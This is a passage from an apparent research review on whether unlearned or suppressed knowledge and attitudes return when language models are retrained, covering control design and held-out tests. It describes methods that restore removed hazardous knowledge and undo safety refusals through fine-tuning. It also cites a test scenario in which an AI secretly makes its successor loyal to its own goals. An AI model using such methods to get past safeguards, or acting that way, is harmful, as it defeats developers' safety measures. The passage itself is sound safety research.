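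That reading goes too far, because a model that had lost the digit should behave like one that never saw it, which would give a ratio of 1. A ratio of 0.27 means that the suppressed model relearned the digit less well than the control. In the first row, this happened because the model was broken. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted images, left it unable to draw recognisable digits of any kind. The last four methods left the image quality almost unchanged, so damage on that scale cannot explain their low ratios, but the unlearning may still have made these models harder to teach.

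The figures are also uncertain because each comes from a single run and 128 generated images. The published ratios are consistent with a control that went from no 1s to about 111 in 128 images, so 20 examples were enough to teach a new digit almost completely. In the face experiment, the control gained about 70 male faces in 128 images, and the suppressed models gained between 93 and 107. Random variation among the generated images is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but nobody knows how much the result would vary between training runs.

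### Suppression can make learning harder

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give much stronger evidence that suppression itself can slow learning. They pretrained language models from scratch on web text after filtering out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. For some models, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps, so that these models became worse at predicting medical text.

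Glarou and Jaggi then retrained every model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
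|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Models suppressed during pretraining were 3 to 20 times as slow to learn medicine in retraining as models that were only filtered. The suppressed models had processed medical documents withheld from the filtered models, but only as examples of what not to predict. At the smallest model size, suppression also made retraining harder when the medical documents stayed in the ordinary training data.

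Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a suppressed attitude is gone. The suppression may instead have left the model resistant to learning it again. Glarou and Jaggi do not know why their models are slow to relearn. They suggest looking inside the models to see how much medical knowledge is left and how it is organised.

The resistance is limited. Every model in the experiment eventually reached the target, and the slowest needed only about 0.01% as many tokens as its pretraining.

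### Giving the control the same suppression

The RMU column is less striking than the last one but matters more for the never-trained control. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, to filtered models, which had little medical knowledge to suppress. These models still needed 34–47% more retraining than filtered models without RMU, so the method slowed learning even in models that had barely learned the subject.

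This is a serious problem for the Anamnesis Index, because leftover knowledge makes a suppressed model learn faster while the suppression itself may slow it down, and the two effects can cancel out. If a suppressed model and an untouched control each need 150 batches, the index is 1 and the unlearning looks perfect. But if the control needs 450 batches after going through the same suppression, the index measured against it is 0.33. In that case, the suppressed model had kept a good deal of its knowledge, and the first comparison missed this because the suppression had also made the model slower to learn.

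The control should therefore get the same suppression as the model under test, as in the hiring example, where both models get the same even-handed fine-tuning. The Korean experiment comes close to this, because the random-weight copy went through the same copying as the formerly bilingual model. The image experiment's controls, however, never underwent unlearning, so the low ratios on digits could reflect the unlearning procedure more than what the models remembered.

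### What the filter takes out and what it misses

No filter is perfect. If it misses some of the target material, the control model learns part of it and relearns faster, which makes the suppressed model's head start look smaller than it is. If the filter removes too much, the control also lacks background knowledge that the suppressed model has, so the suppressed model's ordinary learning looks like recovery.

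*DETER* shows how large this effect can be. Document filtering and token filtering both produce reasonable never-trained controls, but among the largest models, the document-filtered one needed 0.10 million tokens of retraining and the token-filtered one needed 0.23 million. A suppressed model that needed 0.10 million would have an index of 1 against the document-filtered control and about 0.43 against the token-filtered control. The token-filtered model had also lost more of its ability to answer ordinary biology questions, so missing background knowledge may explain part of its slowness.

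Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, varied how much they filtered out of the training data for models that predict the building blocks of proteins. In models with 650 million weights, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Removing proteins from all viruses, and any closely related proteins, raised it by 0.161 nats. The two filtered models are different controls, and neither is obviously the right one.

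Training on related material can also supply part of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model, which has 3 billion weights, on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's performance before any such fine-tuning. This gain cannot be recovery, because the filtered model had never trained on a viral protein.

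For attitudes, it is even harder to separate the text to remove from the text to keep. A filter for ageist passages may also remove reports on age discrimination or advice on training older staff, and with them some of the stereotype knowledge that the hiring control is supposed to keep.

### Matching the starting points

Relearn time depends on how far a model starts from the target as well as how fast it learns. Suppose the target is 76%, the suppressed model starts at 46% and the control at 26%, and both gain one percentage point every four batches. The suppressed model needs 120 batches and the control needs 200. The index is therefore 120/200, or 0.6, even though both models learn at the same rate.

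Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered models needed more tokens to recover than smaller ones, contrary to what they had expected. The larger models improved more with each step, but filtering had set them back further.

A researcher could train the control until it reaches 46% and count batches from there. In the example, both models then need 120 batches, and the index is 1, but the control has already been trained on some of the material. The researcher could instead suppress the other model further, until it also scores 26%, but this may make it more resistant to relearning. Training the suppressed model to copy the control's outputs, as in the Korean experiment, avoids exposing the control to the material and matches the two models much more closely than equalizing a single score does.

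Close matching is important because models with the same score can still differ greatly. Two models that guess at multiple-choice questions both get about 25%, even if one gives the right answer a slightly higher probability every time. For this reason, Glarou and Jaggi use the probability of the correct answer.

A model that starts with a poor score can still relearn quickly. In models with 521 million weights, RMU hurt performance on medical questions more than suppression during pretraining did, but retraining undid RMU's damage with about a tenth as many tokens. In another test, with the smallest models, a change in how training handled suppression made the gap between the suppressed model's starting error on medical papers and an unfiltered model's more than 20 times as large. Nearly all of the extra error disappeared within a few steps of retraining, and the total amount of retraining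 needed hardly changed. Because much of a bad starting score can disappear this quickly, it helps to compare whole learning curves and not just the time to reach a target.

### Learning rates, repeated runs and cost

A learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another, so if a researcher uses only one, the difference in relearning time may reflect that choice. Glarou and Jaggi picked the fastest learning rate separately for each model. This shows how little retraining could bring the knowledge back, which is what someone worried about misuse needs to know. Giving all the models identical training also helps explain why the knowledge returns. Lee and colleagues' result is convincing partly because it holds both with identical training and with the fastest learning rate for each model.

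Researchers also can't measure fast relearning precisely if they test the models too rarely. Maiwald and colleagues tested theirs every 500 steps, and some of the smaller models had already caught up by the first test. Those models could have taken anywhere from a few steps to 500, so an index based on their relearning time would mean little. If a model can learn an attitude from a few dozen examples, researchers would need to test it every few steps.

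Chance also affects these comparisons, because pretraining the same model twice with the data in a different order gives slightly different results. Most of these experiments pretrained each model only once because pretraining is expensive. In the protein study, retraining the largest filtered model until it caught up cost less than $80, while pretraining any one of the models took about 315 billion tokens. This variation might explain a ratio of 0.9, but it could not explain a ratio of 20.

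Distillation could substitute for a control when pretraining one isn't feasible, and it avoids having to decide which of billions of web pages are ageist. A developer could train a new model to imitate the suppressed one, then retrain both on the same hiring decisions. The two would start with nearly the same outputs, but only the suppressed model would have the old weights. If it became biased much faster than its copy, something in those weights helped it relearn the bias.

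This substitute has its own weaknesses. A suppressed model's probabilities may still slightly favour younger applicants, and a copy trained on them can pick up the same bias. The copy would then relearn faster than a true control, and the comparison would understate recovery. The copy may also lack some of the stereotype knowledge that the suppressed model has but rarely shows, which would make the comparison overstate recovery. Making the copy also takes a lot of computing power. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, even the version that only damages the old weights used 60–80% as much as retraining from scratch when they set it to match a filtered model's resistance.

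## Does retraining on one part bring back the rest?

The held-out test is an easier way to look for recovery than building a never-trained control. A researcher retrains the model on some of the suppressed items and tests it on the others. If the retraining data gives no clue to the held-out items and the model still gets them right, it must have kept something of them. Hinton and Plaut saw this kind of return in a small network in 1987, but that network had learned random pairings. Most of what a language model learns is far from random, so the retraining data may give clues to the held-out items.

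### Facts that give no clue to one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, adapted the test to language models. They begin with a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, then the weights would look the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

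I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable doesn't help you predict the other.

To estimate this, Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts at random into a retraining set and a held-out set. The facts have to be independent, so that someone who knew all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, still couldn't work out the last. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. But if the retraining set gave the year a war ended and how long it lasted, even a model that had never learned when the war began could calculate it, so a correct answer wouldn't be evidence that the fact had survived unlearning.

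They assembled four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- exam questions, grouped into ten subject areas with little overlap
- questions about biological and computer security, after a filter for overlapping questions had cut 3,260 of them to 785
- the birth years of people with randomly generated names

In each case, Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 questions and held out 157. Llama 3 8B had learned the first three sets in pretraining, but they had to teach it the birthdays by fine-tuning.

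They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes a model worse at predicting the forgotten text while keeping it good at other text. The second method was RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They measured the result as

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

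For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% under all three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. For the birthdays, the rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two.

These rates include lucky guesses, since the questions had four options. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, but guessing every answer would already give a rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the recovery is (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 81%, so most of the pretrained knowledge came back. The same correction makes the birthday recovery look even smaller. If the original model scores 95%, a rate of 35% means a score of about 33%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

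Deeb and Roger also tried the test on two models whose history they knew. One had never seen any of the birthdays, and after retraining its best held-out score was 31.2%. They had taught the other model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the information was still there. Suppression lowered this model's accuracy to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, far above the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays.

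The result is harder to interpret when retraining recovers nothing. Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays stayed lost because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so those changes are easy to reverse. They also warn that the test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model.

Even small violations of the independence requirement can affect the result. In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and the held-out birthdays came back after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

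### The same test with a never-trained control

*Project Write Up*, a small independent project, tested models that had learned about 200 fictional authors and then unlearned 20 of them. It retrained each model on two of the 20 and measured the probability the model gave to correct answers about the other 18. It also put a control model, which had only ever learned about the remaining 180 authors, through the whole procedure.

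| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.206 | 0.458 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.001 | 0.260 |
| Never-trained control | 0.116 | 0.092 |

(NPO treats the forgotten answers as ones the model should avoid.)

Both unlearned models improved on authors left out of the retraining, and the control did not. However, part of the RMU model's rise can be explained without hidden memory. RMU had pushed its probability far below that of a model never trained on these authors, so undoing the scrambling alone would bring it back to around 0.1. The evidence of recovery is the gap between 0.260 and 0.092. These are single runs on a small model, but the gaps are large.

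### What later unlearning methods achieve

Deeb and Roger's 88% figure comes from methods in use in 2024, and at least one newer method does far better. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "No idea" to questions about what it should forget and to match the original model's answers on everything else. Their method, JensUn, can continue unlearning for longer without ruining the model because it uses a measure of error that stays within fixed limits and changes the model only gently at first.

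They tested it on 100 questions about five fairly obscure historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. After unlearning all five topics, they retrained the model on two and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a narrower test, they retrained it on 10 of the 20 Salem questions, and it answered one of the other 10 correctly.

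The questions ask for particular names, dates and places, which are hard to guess, so a model that never knew the answers should score close to zero. The original model could answer 76 of the 100 questions. If its knowledge was spread evenly across the topics, it knew about 46 of the 60 held-out answers, and 9 is about a fifth of those. That is much less than the older methods left behind, but the number was still rising slowly at the end.

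Singh and colleagues also retrained models on data that contained none of the forgotten facts. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that each model could answer. A question counts as answered if the model answers any of several rewordings correctly.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on unrelated facts | After retraining on facts it was meant to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
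| Gradient difference | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Training towards a refusal with a standard loss | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Longer unlearning made JensUn much harder to reverse, but the model may still have the answers and have learned to reply "No idea" in a way that is hard to undo. Singh and colleagues also tested for hidden knowledge by storing the weights at lower precision, which brings back forgotten answers after some other unlearning methods but didn't after JensUn. This makes it more likely that the answers were removed, although neither test can prove it.

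### Loosely related text can restore forgotten answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that an attacker can recover forgotten information without any of the forgotten data, by retraining the model on related public text. They made a model unlearn hazardous biology and computer security, then retrained it on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that these contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 10. In one version of the experiment, the average rating was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after it and 5.2 after retraining.

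Some of that rise may not be recovered knowledge. The unlearned model often wrote broken sentences, so becoming fluent again would improve its ratings even if it recovered no knowledge. The paragraphs could also have taught it some relevant background. The experiment had no control model that had never learned the material, so it is unclear how much either effect contributed.

A simpler experiment from the same paper avoids both problems. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise long strings of common first names, with the pair "Anthony Mark" repeated at several points. They unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same strings cut off at "Anthony". The word "Mark" was absent from the retraining data, but it often came back:

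| Length of retraining | Pair originally appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

This result clarifies what it means for a held-out item to be independent of the retraining data. The model strongly associates "Anthony" with "Mark", but a model without the original training would have no reason to expect "Mark" after reading the truncated strings. The link can only come from the original training, so its return is recovery. A held-out test must exclude links that any model could infer from the retraining data and look for those that only a model with the original training would have. Where those links are weak, the test may find nothing even if the model still retains the held-out item.

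Hu and colleagues then varied the retraining text. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back 9% of the time, no more than gibberish did. Lists of English women's names, which are much closer in form to the original strings, brought it back 20% of the time.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form?

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) concluded that the topic of the retraining text matters. Their benchmark, BLUR, provides texts that are closely related to the forgotten material, loosely related to it, or meaningless Latin filler. They measured how much a model's answers overlapped with the original model's. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.29 before retraining. It rose to 0.49 after retraining on text about Harry Potter and to 0.35 with text about wizards and magic in general, but stayed at 0.29 with the filler.

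*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this conclusion. The three texts differ in length, so one pass through each gives the model a different amount of training. When the researchers gave every text the same number of training steps and took the best score along the way, related text lost most of its advantage. On Harry Potter, the Latin filler did about as well as the other two.

They propose that shared sentence form matters more than shared topic. To test this, they used a model that had learned about 200 fictional authors and unlearned ten of them. The held-out questions asked for a forgotten author's full name, such as the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. They then compared two retraining sets:

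- **Same topic:** other questions about the same forgotten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won.
- **Same form:** requests for the full names of different authors, whom the model had never unlearned.

In one set of results, retraining on the same-topic questions brought back none of the names even after 47 steps, while retraining on the same-form questions brought back 20% of them after 11 steps and 80% after 23. There were only ten forgotten authors, so each name accounts for about ten percentage points, but the difference is still large. It is more surprising because the same-topic questions repeat the forgotten authors' names.

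Nearly all the answers began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning mostly made the model worse at producing that phrase. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Retraining on other authors' names taught the model to produce the phrase again, so it could also give the names it had seemed to forget.

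This explanation is compatible with recovery, and the control strengthens the case for recovery. A model that had never learned about the ten authors produced none of their names after either kind of retraining, so the names must have been left over from the original learning. But the experiment also shows that a negative result can be misleading. A researcher who had tried only the same-topic questions would have concluded that the names were gone, even though a few words of prompting could bring most of them back.

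Sentence form is probably not the only reason unlearned material returns. Deeb and Roger unlearned plain statements and retrained on multiple-choice questions, and the facts returned despite the change of format. The proposed remedy, unlearning many rewordings of each question, has also had mixed results. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that it blocked the return of the names. But Singh and colleagues used five rewordings of every question with all their methods, and with two of the older methods, 40% or more of the answers still returned.

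*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also tested models trained to refuse the questions or to prefer a refusal over the real answer, which is closer to how developers suppress attitudes. These models stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with ordinary unlearning methods, but nearly all the names returned within a few steps of retraining on questions of the same form. If preference training suppresses stereotypes in a similar way, retraining a model to answer a certain kind of question could be enough to bring a stereotype back.

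### Forgotten, retained and unrelated data

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining on the forgotten data, on related data that the model was meant to keep, and on unrelated data, using the same amount of each. The forgotten data restored performance with the fewest examples.

That ranking can't separate recovery from relearning, because the forgotten data contains the answers. Some of the models plainly learned something new from it. In one case, accuracy on the forgotten material was 78.9% before unlearning and 83.8% after retraining, and recovery alone can't raise accuracy above its original level. Xu and colleagues also report that retraining on a tenth of the forgotten data was often enough to restore performance. Much of that data was computer code and scientific abstracts, which don't meet the independence requirement for held-out recovery, because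 practice on some abstracts helps any model predict others.

Retraining on retained or unrelated data is more informative, and in one case it restored little. Xu and colleagues reduced accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to 37.8% with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Retraining on retained data raised it to 46.9%, recovering 22% of the loss. In a second run with stronger unlearning, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it to 31.5%, recovering 7% of the loss. They describe this forgetting as "seemingly irreversible". The comparison didn't include retraining on a sample of the forgotten items, which might well have restored more.

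### Why stereotypes are harder to hold out

Deeb and Roger note that their test doesn't work for a skill such as coding, because coding is hard to split into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others. Attitudes are also hard to split this way.

Suppose the developer in the hiring example has suppressed its model's attitudes against older applicants and against foreign-born applicants. The developer retrains the model on decisions that favour younger applicants, then tests it on 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, with one person in each pair born abroad. The retraining data contains nothing about birthplace, so this seems to be a fair held-out test.

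But the decisions could teach a rule that applies beyond age. "Prefer the younger applicant" fits all of them, and so does "endorse the culture's stereotypes". A model that picks up the second rule, and has learned the stereotypes about foreigners, will start to reject foreign-born applicants even if it was never biased against them before. This is the toy model's case of an endorsement shared between stereotypes, and narrow training does sometimes change a model's attitudes broadly. Random birthdays have no equivalent rule, because learning that one stranger was born in 1965 doesn't help a model predict when the next one was born.

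A never-trained control measures how much the wider rule contributes. This control never held either attitude, but it knows both stereotypes and has had the same suppression training. The developer trains both models until they pick the younger applicant 80 times out of 100. The results might look like this:

| Model | Picks the native-born applicant before retraining | After retraining on age |
|---|---|---|
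| Suppressed model | 50 | 74 |
| Never-trained control | 50 | 66 |

Without the control, the developer would report that a hidden attitude towards foreigners had come back by 24 points. The control shows that 16 of those points would probably have appeared anyway, so only 8 may be recovery. If the control had stayed at 50, all 24 points would count as possible recovery.

Eight points is also a small difference for a test with 100 pairs per model. The standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so chance alone produces a gap that large fairly often. With 1,000 pairs per model, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

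The control may need training on more decisions than the suppressed model to reach 80. That extra training on the wider rule could distort the comparison, so the developer should also compare the two after equal amounts of training. The control must also have learned the stereotype of foreigners as well as the suppressed model has, or it can't apply the rule to them.

### Choosing what to hold out

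The worst way to divide the material is within a single attitude, for example by retraining on hiring and testing on promotion, because almost any model would apply the same preference to both. Holding out a different group is better, but as the example shows, one rule can still cover both groups.

The safest split uses attitudes whose direction no general rule can predict. A researcher could invent 20 towns and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the model learns to trust or distrust its residents. After suppressing all 20 attitudes, the researcher retrains the model on ten of them and checks the other ten. Any general rule, such as "distrust outsiders", would match half of those ten on average. Guessing would match nine or more only about 1% of the time, so if the model leaned the original way on that many, guesswork would be a poor explanation.

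This design still needs a never-trained control, because the names might not be neutral. Any model might give distrustful answers about a town with a harsh-sounding name, and a few faulty names were enough to change Deeb and Roger's results. The control is easy to make because nothing in the pretraining data mentions these towns. The researcher can take the same pretrained model, skip the lessons about the towns, and then apply the same suppression and retraining.

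The drawback of testing with invented attitudes is that the model learns them by fine-tuning, whereas it learned real stereotypes in pretraining. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by fine-tuning, then applied unlearning methods. With two of these methods, retraining did not bring the birthdays back, yet the same methods failed to remove facts learned in pretraining. Training that only hides a real attitude might likewise remove an invented one.

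For real stereotypes, it is safer to keep the form of the questions in the retraining data but leave out all stereotypes. In the hiring example, the developer could retrain the model on pairs of applicants with the same age and birthplace, one of whom is clearly better qualified. This gives the model practice at choosing between people without rewarding any bias. If it then starts to favour younger applicants among equally qualified ones, it can't have learned that from the retraining data. But a control with knowledge of the stereotype might also start to use it after practice at choosing, so the developer would have to retrain the control on the same pairs before calling the result recovery.

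## Do the findings about facts hold for attitudes?

The clearest evidence of recovery comes from languages, arithmetic and facts. Attitudes may behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data makes retraining harder for precise knowledge, such as the biology in their main experiment, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. They do not expect the same for propensities, such as being toxic, trying to comply with harmful requests or following a set of principles. A model can do any of these without knowing a particular fact.

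A control model that was never trained to hold an attitude may learn it about as fast as a model whose attitude was suppressed returns to it. If so, the return would be relearning, even though the same comparison shows recovery for facts.

### Retraining a model that had read little toxic text

O'Brien and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), with 1.7 billion weights each. One had been trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Both had then gone through instruction tuning that included safety examples.

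The researchers retrained the models on 3,900 harmful requests paired with answers that complied, making five passes in batches of 16, or 1,218 steps. They then tested the models on 250 harmful requests that weren't in the retraining data, and GPT-4o graded whether the models tried to comply and how well they succeeded. In a separate test, the researchers put examples of compliance in the prompt without changing the weights. They also repeated the tests on versions of both models with extra defences, such as circuit breaking.

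On average, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and examples in the prompt moved them much more easily. The models scored similarly on general ability, so the filtered ones were not simply weaker. Circuit breaking, which had held up poorly against retraining on biology, worked well here.

This is the closest existing comparison to a control model that was never trained on the attitude. The two models have the same design and the same kind of safety tuning, and differ mainly in how much harmful text they read in pretraining. If that text had left a strong disposition, the unfiltered model should have changed much more easily than the filtered one. The difference was small, so most of the unfiltered model's change would probably have happened without that text, which favours relearning. The prompting result also fits relearning, since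 a model pretrained on little harmful text changed readily after seeing a few examples.

### Is the filtered model really a control?

The experiment measured compliance, which is a poor measure of prejudice. Filtering removed harmful text, but instruction tuning on about 200,000 ordinary conversations then taught both models to do what users ask. The harmful fine-tuning may only have extended this compliance to requests the models had learned to refuse. In that case, both models recovered the same disposition to comply, and comparing them could not reveal it because both already had it. Testing how the models choose between job applicants would avoid this problem.

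The grades also measure the models only after all 1,218 steps, so two models could get the same score even if the suppressed attitude returned after 50 steps in one and 500 in the other.

Filters also miss some harmful text. Maini and colleagues scored each text for harm with two classifiers and kept the higher score, which catches more harmful text but cannot catch all of it. Safety tuning then exposed the filtered model to some harmful requests, though only paired with refusals. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large models would behave like these small ones. These studies therefore provide modest evidence that compliance is relearned, and weaker evidence about racism or ageism.

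### Harmless training and the loss of refusals

Maini and colleagues had already found that filtering alone did not make safety training last. They safety-tuned several models, which brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in the versions they compared at that stage. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured compliance again.

| Pretraining data | Compliance after maths training |
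|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals of harmful requests added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |

The rewritten texts explain why their subject is sensitive. For example, one turns the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation about racism between a parent and a child.

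Maini and colleagues conclude that safety tuning hides unsafe behaviour without removing it. The first row seems to support them, because maths problems contain no harmful answers for a model to learn from. But the model in the second row complied slightly more often despite having read almost no unsafe text, so its compliance can hardly be the return of something it learned from such text. A simpler explanation is that both models stopped refusing. The comparison is weak evidence that filtering does harm, because the five-point difference may be chance and keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of useful material. It is better evidence that reading unsafe text did not make the first model much more likely to comply.

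In the last two rows, refusals and moral lessons from pretraining still made a difference after safety tuning and maths training. But nobody had suppressed those lessons in between, so the results show that a disposition can persist, not that it can return after being suppressed.

The researchers also inserted a warning tag into unsafe pretraining text, then had the model avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. After maths training, compliance was about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tags only in instruction tuning. They argue that the early tags had a deeper effect. But the 8% figure matches the one for their full recipe, which also included the refusals and moral education, while the other model had standard pretraining. Timing may therefore explain only part of the gap.

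### Exposure can make suppression easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied exposure more directly. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained two models for each mixture and tried several ways of making them less toxic.

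The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, measured with ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups. Preference training here means direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it generates text.

| Share of 4chan text | No treatment | After preference training | With strong steering |
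|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 38.9 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 27.5 | 2.6 |

The exposed model was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after treatment. Strong steering also made it worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering lowered its toxicity to 16.3 with little damage to its predictions. The weakly steered exposed model was both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the strongly steered clean model. The benefit began to shrink once 4chan text made up more than 10% to 15% of the training data.

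Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. They measure the overlap of concept *i* as

entanglement of *i* = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with another concept, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity moves it 0.8 units along the other concept too. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, overlap was greatest for the sequences with the least training data and fell as the researchers added more. A model that has read plenty of toxic text may likewise represent toxicity more separately, so that suppression can target it without disturbing much else.

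These experiments measure only suppression, but they raise a problem for rebound studies, in which the control should be suppressed as much as the model under test. Here the clean model is the control, and the same preference training left it with a toxicity score of 38.9, compared with 27.5 for the exposed model. Because the exposed model starts from a lower score, it could take longer to become toxic again, giving an Anamnesis Index above 1, even if both models relearned at the same rate.

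A more separate representation might also speed up relearning. The exposed models were better at recognising toxic text, so a quick return could come from greater knowledge of toxicity.

### Early text about AI and its lasting effects

*Alignment Pretraining* is a larger study of early exposure, though it concerns text about AI rather than about social groups. Its models have 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained on data with about 1% synthetic documents added, in which AI systems behave well or badly, and one was trained on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. All then received the same later training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

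The test describes a situation and offers one acceptable action and one misaligned action. For example, the situation might be designing a successor system, and the misaligned action might be secretly making the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action when the prompt identified them as AIs.

| Pretraining data | After pretraining | After later training |
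|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad AI behaviour added only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |

Early exposure clearly had effects that survived later training, as recovery requires, though they did not always go in the expected direction. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. This resembles the 4chan result, and the study suggests a similar explanation, that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to target later. The model given such documents only at the end of pretraining stayed worse than the ordinary one. Later training removed most of the differences on broader personality tests.

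Each mixture had only one pretraining run, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations as these questions. But the good examples also cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions, which had no matching documents.

A rebound requires a suppressed tendency to come back, so a surviving difference does not count as one. The study tested for a rebound by training the models further on about 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If the elasticity theory applied here, the models should have drifted towards their rates from the end of pretraining, but they stayed near their rates from the end of later training. The model with bad examples throughout is the most informative case, since its rate had fallen by 24 points and could have risen again.

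This differs sharply from what maths training did to the models in *Safety Pretraining*, perhaps because the tests were different. A model can become more compliant just by losing the habit of refusing, but that would not make it choose the worse of two actions. Harmless training may therefore undo refusals much more easily than it brings back a preference.

Narrow harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, did make the models broadly misaligned, whatever they had read in pretraining. The filtered model had less bad AI behaviour to recover than the others, so this result somewhat favours relearning, though it is little evidence about speed. A direct test would be to match the starting rates of misaligned choices in the filtered model and the one with bad examples throughout, retrain both on such choices, and count the steps each needs to become misaligned. The models are public, so nobody would have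 to repeat the expensive pretraining.

### Does removing bias before fine-tuning help?

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) asked the related question of whether a language model can ever fully forget toxic pretraining text through later training. Further training made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but some prompts still led them to produce toxic text. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported a more hopeful result. When models were fine-tuned to reduce bias and then learned a new task with no further bias measures, the benefit could carry over.

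Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) doubted that such early corrections are enough in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Reducing the bias in its word representations before fine-tuning barely changed the bias in its decisions afterwards. For example, it was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

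Their experiment also had an unusually strict control, a copy of RoBERTa with random weights and no pretraining. After fine-tuning on the biographies, its biases across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. For comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people, the correlation was 0.64. Much of the bias could therefore come from the fine-tuning data, without any earlier attitude.

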